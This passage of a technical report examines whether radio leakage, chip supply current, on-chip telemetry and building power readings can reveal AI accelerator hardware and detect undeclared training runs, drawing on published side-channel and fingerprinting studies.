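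So leakage from a memory clock is evidence that a graphics card is working, but it doesn't show what kind of work the card is doing. Even a regular rhythm can be misleading. The Google home page has a blinking cursor in its search box, and each blink made the graphics card redraw part of the page, so the signal peaked every 0.6 seconds. A large training run repeats at a similar rate, about once a second.

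A training run moves far more data than a cursor does, and an observer close to the machine could probably tell the two apart by the strength and shape of each cycle. Strength helps much less when the distance is unknown, because a busy card far away can produce the same reading as a nearly idle one nearby.

### What the law allows a computer to emit

Regulators limit radio leakage from electronics to protect radio, television and wireless communication, not to keep a computer's activity secret. The limits are loose enough that a sensitive receiver can pick up a compliant machine.

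Above 960 MHz, the US limits in eCFR's *Radiated emission limits* allow Class A equipment, which is meant for commercial and industrial sites, to produce a field of up to 300 microvolts per metre at 10 m. The limit for other equipment is 500 microvolts per metre at 3 m. According to emcweb, an engineering reference site, far-field strength falls by 20 dB for each tenfold increase in distance. The Class A limit is therefore equivalent to 1,000 microvolts per metre at 3 m, twice the limit for other equipment.

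The international standard CISPR 32 has practically the same Class A limit as the US rules between 3 and 6 GHz. Its limits between 1 and 3 GHz used to be stricter, but Rohde & Schwarz (2021), a maker of test equipment, reports that a 2019 revision relaxed them by 4 dB to match the US rules.

The corresponding power is tiny. For a source that radiates equally in all directions, a field of E volts per metre at r metres implies a power of

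P = E²r² / 30

For the Class A limit, this is 0.001² × 3² / 30, or 0.3 millionths of a watt. The limit applies to each 1 MHz slice of the spectrum, so a machine that leaks over a wide band can emit more in total. Manufacturers therefore spread the clock's frequency, which lowers the peak without reducing the total energy. According to Zhan and colleagues, many memory clocks would exceed the limits if all their energy stayed at one frequency.

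For equipment outside Class A, the limit works out at 0.075 millionths of a watt per megahertz. A 5 GHz signal of that power, picked up 10 m away with a small antenna and an ordinary receiver, would be about as strong as the receiver's own noise. Xiao and colleagues lost the signal at about that distance, so a graphics card that works properly and meets the limit can still be readable from across a room. When Zhan and colleagues reported their findings to the manufacturers, NVIDIA said it was always looking for ways to reduce emissions from future boards. AMD said it had identified no effective fix.

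### Ten thousand accelerators at 600 metres

If each of a site's 10,000 accelerators leaked as much as the card that Xiao and colleagues could read from 6 m, the total signal in free space at a public road 600 m away would be as strong as that of a single card at 6 m. Moving 100 times farther away reduces the received power by a factor of 10,000 (40 dB), but 10,000 accelerators emitting independently radiate 10,000 times as much power as one.

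The combined signal does not carry the same information as the signal from one accelerator, because the patterns of different accelerators overlap. If the power received from each accelerator averages P and typically varies by σ as layers start and finish, the power received from N accelerators doing unrelated work averages N × P but varies by only √N × σ, because the variations partly cancel. With 10,000 accelerators, the average is 10,000 times larger but the variation is only 100 times larger, so the observer would receive an almost constant hiss. To see variations as strong as those from one card at 6 m, they would have to move in to 60 m, and even then they would see a mixture of thousands of patterns, not the layers of any particular network.

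Synchronised training is an exception. If all 10,000 accelerators start and finish their steps together, their variations add up to N × σ, and in free space the training cadence would be as strong at 600 m as one card's pattern is at 6 m. The radio pattern might look quite different from the one in the power supply. Gargiulo and Kulp saw the optimizer's update as a dip in current, but the update involves heavy memory traffic, so it could well appear as a peak in the leakage. None of the four radio studies recorded a training run, so this remains a prediction.

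Racks and walls would absorb much of the signal. Each 20 dB of shielding cuts the range by a factor of ten. If metal server cases, rack doors and outer walls together weakened the signal by 40 dB, the synchronised pattern would be readable at 6 m instead of 600 m, so an observer would have to be right next to the building or inside it. The radio studies did not measure how much a rack or a data-centre wall absorbs, and this is the largest uncertainty in the estimate.

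The observer could recover some of this loss. A dish 3 m across collects roughly 10,000 times as much power at 5 GHz (a gain of 40 dB) as a small antenna that receives from all directions. But at 600 m its beam would be only about 15 m wide, so it would miss most of the accelerators in a large hall. Recording for a minute, instead of the tenth of a second or so typical of Xiao and colleagues' recordings, could add another 13 dB, but only if the background were steady. Sources such as a neighbour's Wi-Fi would probably make it vary, as the background did aboard the Slava.

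The assumption that every accelerator leaks like a consumer graphics card is also doubtful. An H200 has its memory stacked inside the same package as the processor, with connections a few millimetres long, whereas the cards in these experiments have memory chips spread over a circuit board. Shorter wires generally radiate less. The legal limit applies to a complete server, so a server with eight accelerators must meet the same limit as a server with one. Ten thousand accelerators in 1,250 servers, all emitting as much as Class A allows, would together radiate about 0.4 milliwatts per megahertz. A Wi-Fi router sending 100 milliwatts over a 20 MHz channel radiates more than ten times as much per megahertz.

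Detecting a large site from a few hundred metres may still be possible, especially if its walls let radio waves through. Identifying it as an AI data centre would be much harder. Ordinary servers and network switches are subject to the same limits, and their memory and processors have clocks too, so an observer could not determine the kind of equipment inside from the total amount of leakage. The rhythm of synchronised training is the best candidate for a more specific signature, and looking for it with a power meter also requires fewer assumptions than looking for any other part of the signal.

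An inspector inside the building could get within 6 m of any accelerator, but dozens or hundreds of others would also be within that range. Xiao and colleagues expect that several antennas could separate the signals from GPUs of the same model, but leave this for future work. They also suggest hiding a network from their method by running other networks on the same GPU at the same time. Neighbouring machines in a data hall might have a similar effect.

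## Whether leakage identifies the chip itself

Leakage might show that an unfamiliar chip is an AI accelerator, or that it is one particular unit. The radio studies of graphics cards don't test either possibility directly, because the researchers always knew which card they were recording. But one of the studies shows how much the leakage depends on the card.

### From one graphics card to another

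Xiao and colleagues took the program that names a network's layers, trained it on recordings from one graphics card, and tested it on the other four. If all the cards leaked in the same way, the program would have worked equally well on each. These are the percentages of the time that it named the right type of layer:

| Tested on | Trained on RTX 3060 | Trained on 3060 Ti | Trained on 3070 | Trained on 4060 | Trained on 4060 Ti |
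|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 | 97.8 | 91.6 | 87.5 | 76.8 | 65.3 |
| RTX 3060 Ti | 93.1 | 97.5 | 95.4 | 74.4 | 60.3 |
| RTX 3070 | 87.4 | 94.4 | 97.5 | 75.3 | 65.2 |
| RTX 4060 | 79.2 | 74.6 | 71.3 | 97.8 | 82.2 |
| RTX 4060 Ti | 68.5 | 68.5 | 66.9 | 88.9 | 97.5 |

The program scored about 97.6% on the card it was trained on. On a different card of the same generation, it averaged 91.6% for the 30 series and 85.5% for the 40 series (the paper's text swaps these two figures). On a card from the other generation, it averaged 70.5%.

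The leakage therefore depends on the hardware, and similar cards leak in similar ways. The RTX 3060 Ti and the 3070, which gave some of the best results for each other, use the same NVIDIA chip design. The 40 series has a much larger cache (fast memory on the chip), so less data should travel to the external memory, whose traffic shapes the signal. That may explain some of the drop between generations, but the experiment did not separate the causes.

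Changing the software can matter as much as changing the hardware. On the RTX 3060 Ti, a program trained on networks running under the software library PyTorch scored 97.1% on other PyTorch networks but only 66.9% on networks running under another library, TensorFlow, slightly below the average when moving between hardware generations. If a recording matches a reference poorly, an observer can't tell from that alone whether the chip is different or the same chip is running different software.

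These results suggest that a program could learn to tell a 30-series card from a 40-series card, at least if both ran familiar software. They provide little evidence about whether it could recognise an AI accelerator, because all five cards were consumer NVIDIA models, which people also buy for games, and the experiment included no ordinary processors or mining chips.

Engineers have classified other electronics by their stray emissions. In *Neural Network Detection and Identification of Electronic Devices*, Weng, Dong and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise several radio receivers. In *EM-ID*, Sample and Yang (2016) proposed using emissions to track devices without attaching tags. These methods work by matching a signal to a device that the researchers have already recorded. They are also harder to apply when several devices run at once, as in a data hall, because the features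 of their signals overlap (*Classification of Unintended Radiated Emissions in a Multi-Device Environment*).

### Google's Edge TPU

Unlike a gaming card, a TPU is built only for AI. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) measured leakage from the Edge TPU, a small chip that runs trained models inside other devices. The Edge TPU performs up to 4 trillion operations a second on about 2 watts, while an H100 performs about 500 times as many on 700 watts.

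The researchers removed the fan and heat sink from a circuit board carrying the chip and moved an electromagnetic probe over the chip's surface in a 10-by-10 grid. Google does not disclose the clock frequency, so they looked for it in the spectrum. They ignored frequencies up to 240 MHz, which the board uses for Wi-Fi, video output and other functions, and found a strong peak at 500 MHz. They then compared this with the chip's published performance. They assumed that the chip has a grid of 64 by 64 multipliers. If each does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, the total is

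64 × 64 × 2 × 500 million ≈ 4.1 trillion operations per second

which agrees with the advertised 4 trillion.

The researchers placed the probe where the 500 MHz signal was strongest and recovered the layer settings of 18 real models with an average accuracy of 99.91%. They ran thousands of candidate layers on the board and looked for the one whose leakage matched. Recovering each layer took about three hours.

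The clock measurement is a rare case of learning something about an accelerator's hardware from its leakage without an earlier recording for comparison. But the researchers already knew that the chip was an Edge TPU. A peak at 500 MHz would not have been enough to identify it, because other digital circuits can run at that frequency too. Many chips, including graphics cards, also change their clock frequency as they run.

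Nobody appears to have published measurements of the radio or magnetic fields around a data-centre TPU. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), on protecting TPUs against this kind of spying, also concerns the Edge TPU. The closest substitute is *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025), a study of greenhouse gases that uses electricity readings from Google's TPU v5e and v5p machines. Sensors in the power supplies record the average power of each four-chip tray over five minutes. A typical large training run completes about 300 steps in that time, so these readings could show a tray's average load but not the individual steps.

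### Thirty identical laptops

Telling apart two units of the same model might seem harder than telling apart two models, but the experimental evidence for it is stronger. It relies on small differences that arise in manufacturing. The power that a processor core uses in switching its transistors is roughly

P = ½ × C × V² × A × F

where C is the capacitance of its transistors and wires, V is the supply voltage, A measures how often the transistors switch, and F is the clock frequency. Transistor sizes vary slightly from one chip to the next, as do working voltages and frequencies. Two chips running the same program therefore draw slightly different currents, which produce slightly different magnetic fields.

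*DeMiCPU* (Cheng, Ji and colleagues, 2019) used these fields to recognise 70 laptops and 20 phones, including 30 ThinkPad T430 laptops with the same processor and operating system. A program on each device held its processor at full load while a magnetic sensor resting on the case recorded for half a second. The researchers reduced each recording to 15 numbers, most describing the shape of its frequency spectrum, and compared these with 20 earlier recordings from the same device.

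Of the recordings the system accepted as coming from a particular device, 99.1% did (the precision), and it accepted 99.1% of the recordings it should have accepted (the recall). For the 30 identical laptops, the figures were 98.7% and 98.6%. Precision and recall across all 90 devices were still above 98% even when the sensor took only 1,000 readings a second.

On one laptop, the field was strongest above the S and D keys. When the researchers opened the case, they found two coils from the processor's voltage regulator directly underneath. To see whether the fingerprint came from the processor or the regulator, they swapped the processors of two laptops of the same model. All four combinations of processor and laptop gave different patterns, so the fingerprint depends on both the processor and the laptop it is in. If the same is true of accelerators, repairing the voltage regulators could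 make a genuine unit look like a substitute.

In tests on five of the devices, the fingerprint still worked after a change of operating system, at processor temperatures from 43 to 90 °C, and with the fan on or off. Sensor position mattered much more. Accuracy stayed above 99% only when the sensor was within 8 mm of its original spot. *To See or Not to See* (2025), a survey of device fingerprinting, lists short range as a general weakness of electromagnetic methods. *CPU-Auth* (2026) adds that DeMiCPU needs physical access and special hardware, and that its results come only from a laboratory.

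Error rates that seem small among 90 devices would cause many false rejections in a data centre. If an inspector checked 10,000 accelerators once each with a recall of 98.6%, the system would reject about 140 genuine units. Cheng and colleagues propose repeating the measurement. With a stricter threshold, one round accepts 97.0% of genuine laptop recordings, and they expect two rounds to raise this to 99.9%. Independent errors would give that figure, since 0.03 × 0.03 is about 0.001. But a unit whose electronics had changed with age could fail every time, and the experiment lasted only 30 days.

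An operator might also try to forge a fingerprint. The researchers recorded the fields of five devices and replayed each ten times through a home-made coil. None of the replays passed. This is only weak evidence that forgery is impractical, because a government could afford better equipment.

### Fingerprints of GPUs

There seems to be no equivalent study of the magnetic or radio fields of identical GPUs. But researchers have told identical GPUs apart by running software on them, so the underlying manufacturing differences exist. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) did this through a web browser by measuring small differences in speed between the parts of a GPU that draw graphics.

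Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tested 24 H200s rented through a cloud provider. Their program makes different parts of the chip try to increase a shared counter at the same time. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip, and a record of that order is the fingerprint. A single run of about 2.9 seconds identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100%. They have not yet established whether the fingerprint survives transport, a restart or a change of temperature.

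Since H200s differ enough for a program to tell them apart, their magnetic fields probably differ too. An H200 also draws far more current than a laptop processor, which should make the field stronger. But a data-centre server packs several accelerators close together under large heat sinks or cold plates, and an inspector would have to place the sensor within millimetres of the same spot each time. For a declared chip that can run an inspector's code, the software test looks much easier. A magnetic test would be more useful if the inspector did not trust the software, but even DeMiCPU relies on a program to hold the processor at a known load.

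### The Brooklyn bitcoin miner

Regulators have occasionally traced stray emissions to a single machine from outside a building. In 2017, T-Mobile complained to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) about interference with its 700 MHz mobile network in Brooklyn. On 30 November, FCC agents used direction-finding equipment to trace the emissions to a private home. The resident identified the device as an Antminer S5, a bitcoin-mining machine, according to a letter the FCC later sent him, quoted in Fierce Network's *T-Mobile's 700 MHz network stumbles over interference from bitcoin miner Brooklyn*. The interference stopped when he turned the device off, according to Steptoe's *Bitcoin captures the attention of yet another regulator*.

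The agents traced the emissions to an address, but the resident told them what kind of machine was producing them. Switching the machine off confirmed that it was the source. Direction finding identifies a machine by its location, so it needs no earlier recording, but it does not reveal the machine's type.

The interference may not have been typical of Antminers, either. Inside Global Tech's *FCC bitcoin mining equipment is causing interference to T-Mobile in Brooklyn* (2018) reports that the FCC's letter limited its finding to this one device. CommLawBlog's *FCC challenges bitcoin miner but not for mining bitcoins* (2018) lists the miner alongside other sources of interference, including a well pump and several light fittings. A standard FCC letter about interference suggests a similar way to find the source, which is to identify the circuit that stops the noise when switched off and then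 unplug the devices on it.

A search for hidden accelerators could not rely on such a conspicuous leak, because an operator could replace or shield the faulty machine. Koopmanschap and Barten list electromagnetic sensing as one possible way to find undeclared sites, but they do not estimate how small a site it could detect, because concealment can suppress the signal.

### What the observer must already have recorded

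Interpreting leakage requires a reference, as interpreting gamma-ray lines does. One table of gamma-ray energies works for every sample of an isotope, but references for leakage apply much less widely.

How specific the reference recording must be depends on the question. A recording from another unit of the same type may be enough to read a chip's workload. Sharma (2025), in *Electromagnetic Side-Channel Analysis of Deep-Learning Architectures on Reconfigurable Edge Hardware*, trained a program on leakage from one AI accelerator and used it to work out the structure of a network running on a separate device. Recognising the hardware type would require a reference that covers the chip model and, judging by the results with PyTorch and TensorFlow, the software as well. Published specifications can sometimes replace part of a recording, as they did for the Edge TPU's clock.

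An inspector can buy a commercial GPU and record its leakage, but could not do this for a chip that a country designed and built in secret. The secret chip's leakage might resemble that of known accelerators, although the drop between two generations from the same manufacturer is a reason to doubt a close match.

To recognise an individual chip, the inspector needs an earlier recording of it. *EM Fingerprints* (2020) proposes detecting substituted hardware with a reference recording made once, possibly when the device is first set up. Tee and Happel would register every chip before its sale. DeMiCPU's 20 reference recordings take ten seconds in total per chip. At that rate, recording the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide would take 6.4 years with one sensor, or under a month with a hundred. That would be manageable, but many of those chips are already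 inside servers, where placing a sensor is much harder than in a factory.

Registering chips would not help inspectors identify one that was never registered. Cheng and colleagues tested their system on devices it had not seen before, and it rejected them 98.7% of the time on average. If that rate applies to each comparison and the errors are independent, a new device checked against all 85 registered ones would falsely match at least one about two-thirds of the time. The system works much better when the inspector only has to check whether a device is a particular registered one.

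## The supply current of a single H200

An inspector who already knows that a chip is an H200 may still want to know what it is doing. The best evidence that a sensor can tell comes from Gargiulo and Kulp, who distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy by measuring the current in the chip's power cable.

### A coil around the power cable

In 2022, Maia and colleagues held a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of a graphics card's power cable while the card ran neural networks. The current fell sharply each time the card finished one operation and prepared to start the next, which divided the signal into segments. On a Titan V card, their program identified the correct operation for 96.8% of the readings. The signal depended on the kind of operation and the amount of data, but not on the values the card multiplied.

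A sensor like this measures the field at one point, so its reading changes with its position and angle. Gargiulo and Kulp's Rogowski probe avoids the problem by going all the way around the conductors. The magnetic field added up around a closed loop depends only on the current passing through the loop, so it matters little where the wires sit inside the coil. When the current I changes, the changing field induces a voltage

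V = M × dI/dt

where M depends on the coil's dimensions. Adding up this voltage over time gives the current.

A steady current induces no voltage in the probe, so the probe cannot measure average power or distinguish an H200 drawing a steady 300 watts from one drawing a steady 600. The probe used on the H200 responds to changes between 34 Hz and 30 MHz, so the experiment measured only the ripple in the current.

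### Sorting 930 recordings

Gargiulo and Kulp ran inference and three forms of training on 17 openly available language models with between 4 and 21 billion parameters. The forms of training were full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter; low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts a small set of added parameters; and gradient accumulation, which processes several batches before each update. They recorded each model ten times under each of these four workloads, for 680 recordings. They also made ten recordings of each of 25 programs unrelated to running a language model, which brought the total to 930.

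Each recording lasted five seconds and contained about 50 million readings. The researchers reduced it to 30 numbers, of which 22 describe the frequency spectrum and eight describe how the ripple's strength varies over time. None depends on the overall strength of the signal. They gave these numbers to two random forests, each of which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The first classified the work as AI or non-AI, and the second classified AI work as training or inference.

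For each test, the researchers withheld all the recordings of some language models from the forests' training data, so the 97% accuracy does not come from recognising familiar models. Labelling every recording as "training" would have been right 55% of the time. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.955 across the three classes.

The very fast sampling was almost unnecessary, since accuracy was still 94.6% with 38,000 readings a second instead of ten million. Frequencies above 20 kHz contained less than 0.5% of the ripple's power during inference and during the forward and backward passes of training, and about 1.5% during the optimizer update. The phases differed most clearly below 200 Hz. The $3 sensor from 2022 took 47,000 readings a second, so a cheap sensor might be fast enough, although it would pick up more noise than a coil around the cable.

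Training and inference used the same batch size for each model, which makes the comparison fair. But inference consisted only of forward passes over whole blocks of text, as in prefill, so none of the recordings included decode.

### Why the optimizer update stands out

The forward and backward passes multiply large matrices. Each number the chip fetches from memory is used in many multiplications, so the arithmetic circuits stay busy. The optimizer update doesn't reuse numbers this way. For each parameter, the chip fetches the current value, its gradient and usually one or two running averages, does a few simple calculations, and writes the results back. It spends most of the update waiting for memory, with much of its arithmetic hardware idle, and the current becomes quieter. Gargiulo and Kulp expect this to be the explanation but did not test it separately.

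They measured the depth of the resulting dip as

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average) / (median over the recording)

where both quantities refer to the strength of the ripple. The forward and backward passes are fairly flat and give a depth near zero, while an update usually gives a much larger value. A dip is not enough by itself, because a chip that briefly has nothing to do also goes quiet. The researchers therefore checked the frequencies inside the dip as well. During an update, most of the remaining power was below 10 kHz. During idleness, high-frequency noise and a tone at 500 kHz dominated.

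The dip is a more useful feature than a regular rhythm, because training has to update the parameters at some point and inference never does. It should therefore appear on other accelerators too, though its depth will depend on how fast their memory is compared with their arithmetic. Its length depends on how many parameters the update changes, so LoRA produces a shorter dip than full fine-tuning.

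The researchers arranged the runs so that every training recording contained at least one complete update. For three of the larger models, for example, a cycle of gradient accumulation took between 1.06 and 1.24 seconds. The results don't show how well the method would work on five seconds of training that contained no update.

### How close the non-AI programs come to AI

The 25 programs in the non-AI class were:

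| Kind of work | Programs |
|---|---|
| None | Idle GPU |
| Operations common in AI | Matrix multiplication in two 16-bit formats, with 8-bit integers, and with tall matrices; convolution; softmax; layer normalisation; picking the largest values from a list |
| Scientific calculation | Two kinds of Fourier transform; multiplication by a sparse matrix |
| Sorting and counting | Sums, running sums, sorting, histograms, random numbers |
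| Moving or lightly changing data | Copying, transposing, reading and writing at random positions, transfers from the main computer, simple arithmetic on each number |
| Stress tests | Overloading the chip's cache; many threads competing to change the same number |

Eight of the 25 are building blocks of neural networks, so their arithmetic is about as close to that of AI as possible. The classifier could not have relied on matrix multiplication alone, because it had to classify a program that only multiplies matrices as non-AI.

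The comparison is easy in another respect, because each program repeats one operation for five seconds while a language model alternates between many. The forests may therefore have learned to separate varied work from repetitive work. A weather simulation or a film renderer also alternates between operations, and a simulation often repeats the same time step thousands of times. The collection included no complete application of this kind, so the experiment provides little evidence about the look-alikes an inspector would be most likely to find in a data centre.

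The classifier also could not recognise other hardware, because it labels every recording as training, inference or non-AI work. It would give one of these labels even to the current of an ordinary processor or an electric motor.

The 500 kHz tone may come from a voltage regulator, since these often switch at a few hundred kilohertz. But regulators in other electronics run at similar frequencies, and nobody has checked whether the tone is unique to the H200.

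### Readings from nine kinds of GPU

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the GPU's own sensors and covered more hardware and more realistic programs. NVIDIA's chips report their power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and data traffic through the NVML software library. The study collected nine such readings once a second from nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre accelerator. Its 1,404 runs included physics simulation, cryptocurrency mining, 3D rendering and video processing.

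Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the other work as training. When they trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy was above 99% whichever model they left out. Training on a single GPU model worked much less well, and classifiers trained only on consumer cards were often right less than half the time on data-centre chips. Gargiulo and Kulp had only one H200, so Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier might need examples from several other chips before it worked reliably on a new one.

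Maia and colleagues found a similar pattern with their magnetic sensor. A program trained on one GTX 1080 correctly labelled 94.5% of readings from another in a different computer. On cards withheld from training, accuracy ranged from 61.3% for the oldest model to 93.9% for a GTX 1080, for which the training cards included other 1080s. The signals from the two GTX 1080s were similar enough for reading a network's layers, but they could still differ in small ways, like those that distinguished identical laptops.

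Rahman and Tajdari's success on unfamiliar GPUs is encouraging for identifying workload class, because features that look the same on every chip are good for recognising training. Those features cannot identify the chip, so the result is no evidence that current can identify hardware type.

Rahman and Tajdari also tested whether arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory, would be enough to recognise training. They calculated it for 286 configurations on an H100 that involved no training, and about 35% fell within the range typical of training. An image classifier could reach that range just by processing larger batches, so a detector needs to look at how the load changes over time.

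An outside sensor might not match their accuracy. Some of their readings, such as the amount of memory in use, have no direct counterpart in the supply current. Their test for whether a workload is AI relies heavily on peak memory use and power level, and the Rogowski probe measures neither.

The on-chip readings have a different weakness. They reach the inspector through the operator's software, so an operator could invent values or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if tamper-resistant hardware protects the readings. They compared the GPU's reported power with the power an ordinary smart plug measured at the wall for a desktop computer. Across 13 normal workloads, wall power rose by 0.97 watts for each extra watt the GPU reported, with a typical error of 38 watts. An outside meter could therefore expose a large falsehood about power but not a small one, and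 it could not check the other eight readings.

### The magnetic line of a mining program

Cryptocurrency mining on GPUs has a more distinctive signature than AI does. *MagTracer* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) used the same $3 sensor as the 2022 study, attached to the outside of the computer's case, to detect malware that mines on other people's machines. Rui Xiao told Communications of the ACM that the team measured the magnetic field because measuring the power directly would have meant "snipping wires".

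On a GTX 1080 Ti, mining produced a spectral line at about 1.5 kHz that deep-learning training, 3D graphics, video decoding and a physics simulation did not. A mining program computes an enormous number of hashes, which are short codes derived from data. The GPU works through them in batches, and the current peaks once per batch. The frequency of the line is therefore

f = H / (n × t)

where H is the number of hashes per second, n is the number of processor blocks on the GPU, and t is the number of hashes each block can work on at once. For the GTX 1080 Ti, 33 million divided by 28 × 800 gives about 1,470 Hz. Across 14 GPU models, calculations like this came within an average of 4.5% of the measured frequency.

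The detector recognised 98.6% of one-second recordings of mining and wrongly flagged less than 0.7% of other work on every card. The other work was 80 tasks, including 13 kinds of deep-learning training, and 36 of the tasks kept the GPU at least as busy as mining did. Jay Abbott, a security specialist quoted by Communications of the ACM, still wanted to see false-alarm rates for similar programs such as hash cracking or rendering. The 80 tasks included 11 games and graphics programs and five cryptographic programs, but a larger set of hashing programs would be a harder test.

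This line is the supply-current pattern most like a gamma-ray line, because an observer can calculate roughly where it should be from the GPU's specifications. But it identifies mining rather than the GPU, because different mining programs have different hash rates and Xiao and colleagues had to allow a range of frequencies for each card. A line at 1.2 kHz fits 13 of their 14 cards. Training has no equivalent formula based only on the chip, because the length of a step also depends on the model and batch size the operator chooses.

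The sensor worked from 24 cm outside a metal case and 28 cm outside a plastic one. In a small server room with more than 30 machines, it detected 97.4% of mining recordings and raised no false alarms. A detector trained on the GTX 1080 Ti caught an average of 83.3% of mining recordings on the other cards, and 49% on the worst. An inspector would most likely use such a detector to check an operator's claim that a group of GPUs is mining. The study did not include the specialised chips in a bitcoin mine, and their current may look quite different.

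### Comparing a chip with its declaration

A classifier's results depend on the examples it learned from. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built two classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp's data and applied them to new recordings from an H200. Both recognised all the ordinary training, and neither mistook decode for training. However, one mislabelled 2.4% of prefill as training, and the other, which had learned from a larger collection of training recordings, mislabelled all of it.

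Kimpson's alternative learns from a single class, the declared workload, so it does not need examples of training. The operator declares what the chip will run, the inspector records the current while the chip runs it, and a detector later flags any current that looks different from that recording. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* also uses a single-class method, but with power readings from the GPU itself.

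The declared work was a small language model (168 million parameters) running prefill, running decode or sitting idle. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current in total, including recordings of training and unrelated programs for testing. The detector, an isolation forest, splits recordings into groups by comparing randomly chosen features with random cut-off values. It takes fewer splits to isolate an unusual recording than one that resembles many others. Kimpson set the threshold so that the detector flagged 5% of a separate set of recordings of declared work.

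The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. Kimpson then ran it continuously on a day of recordings in which 188 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, interrupted the declared inference. An alarm started when the detector flagged three of five successive windows, each beginning one second after the last. The detector caught all 188 episodes. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, and the median delay for the rest was 3.0 seconds.

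There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generated text for less than half an hour. No false alarm occurred during text generation, but that period was too short to rule out a rate of six per hour. Even one false alarm every 8.8 hours would give a site with 10,000 chips about 27,000 a day. Inspectors could not investigate them all, so they would need a stricter rule or a second source of evidence.

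The detector also raises alarms for permitted work that is missing from its reference recordings, because it measures how much the current differs from that of the declared work, not how much it resembles that of training. When Kimpson left prefill out of the reference, the detector flagged every window of prefill. Prefill and decode are both ordinary inference, but they draw current differently because prefill keeps the arithmetic circuits busy while decode waits for memory. During non-AI programs, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time. It also went off for a run that calculated every training update but discarded it, so the model learned nothing.

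An alarm therefore means that the work is undeclared, and the inspector still has to find out what it is. This method could work for an operator who runs a few stable programs. A cloud company whose customers change their software every day would have to keep adding to the declaration, and Kimpson did not test how well the detector works with a long declaration.

References also go out of date, or are too narrow to begin with. A reference made from about four minutes of decode flagged 11% of the rest of the same run and 29% of decode on other days. Recording the reference over several days largely solved the problem, and the full detector flagged 0.6% of decode on the test day.

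A badly assembled reference can make the detector fail without warning. In one test, the detector learned from recordings that contained only decode, but the recordings used to set its threshold also included idle time. The threshold rose so far that the detector missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms. An inspector can catch this fault by running some known training, of which the working detector flagged all and the faulty one flagged 0.17%. Kimpson compares the reference to the template in warhead inspections, where inspectors measure one warhead and compare others with it. In both cases, inspectors must first be sure that the reference is genuine.

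### From one card to a data centre

Kimpson, like Gargiulo and Kulp, used a single H200. The same company, Amodo Design, hosted the hardware for both studies, so they may have used the same card. Neither study shows how much the current varies between H200s, or what happens when hundreds of them train one model together. An operator could also disguise training as other work. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, this slowed training by 28% to 69% and sometimes made it harder to detect.

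Physical access is the larger obstacle. The inspector has to open the server, put a coil around the right wires and make sure nobody moves it. The H200 NVL in these experiments is a card with its own power cable. It also draws some current through its slot, which the probe misses. Many AI servers use a version of the H200 that plugs into a shared circuit board, with no separate cable for each chip. An inspector would then need sensors built into the board, or would have to measure the supply of several chips at once, which neither study tried.

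A site with 10,000 accelerators would need 10,000 probes, one per chip, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect the regulator would probably need staff on site continuously. Measuring farther up the power supply would take far fewer instruments, but these results don't directly apply there, because the probe responds only to changes faster than 34 Hz. A building meter that takes ten readings a second cannot capture changes faster than 5 Hz.

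## The rhythm of training at a building's power meter

A building's power meter is too slow to record the ripple from a single H200, but it can record the rise and fall in power that happens about once a second during training, as thousands of accelerators compute and exchange results in step. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that five minutes of readings would be enough to detect at least 96% of training runs whose operators do nothing to hide them, with a 1% false-alarm rate. They tested this on simulated power data because companies keep measurements of whole sites private.

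### A cycle with two phases

The simulation uses a model of training power from Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, who built it to study whether data centres could destabilise the grid. Their model reduces each training step to a high-power phase of computing and a low-power phase of exchanging gradients. The main assumptions are:

- A run completes between 0.5 and 1.5 steps a second, depending on the model, the batch size and the hardware. Its cadence is therefore 0.5 to 1.5 Hz.
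- The high-power phase takes up 55% to 80% of each step.
- Power drops by an average of 30% during the exchange.
- The length of individual steps varies randomly by about 10%.

Ko and Zhu took these values from published studies of GPUs and from grid reports that linked AI data centres to oscillations near 1 Hz. They could not compare the resulting power curves with measurements from a large site, but researchers at Amazon's cloud business and at Meta told them the curves matched their experience. This feedback is useful but much weaker than a numerical test.

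Any pattern that repeats f times a second is a sum of smooth waves at f, 2f, 3f and so on. If power alternates between two levels that differ by ΔP, and spends a fraction d of each cycle at the higher level, the wave at f has an amplitude of

A = (2/π) × ΔP × sin(πd)

This wave appears in the spectrum as a line at the training cadence. Random variation in step length broadens the line, but only to about 0.06 Hz when the cadence is 1 Hz.

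Ko and Zhu did not model inference, so Kimpson and colleagues built their own model. They assumed that inference has no stable rhythm and represented text generation as random noise between 0.1 and 4 Hz, with short extra pulses when servers read new prompts. They deliberately made this noise strong, so its total fluctuation near 1 Hz is larger than that of training, but it has no narrow spectral line. This part of the model is less reliable than the training part because it is not based on measurements.

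### Ten thousand accelerators in step

Kimpson and colleagues use a peak of 850 watts for each accelerator board. If 10,000 boards drop by 30% together, the total swing is

10,000 × 850 W × 0.3 = 2.55 MW

With a steady 250 watts per board added for other equipment, the building's power draw peaks at about 11 MW and swings by almost a quarter of that. If the high-power phase lasts two-thirds of each training step, the wave at the step frequency has an amplitude of 1.4 MW.

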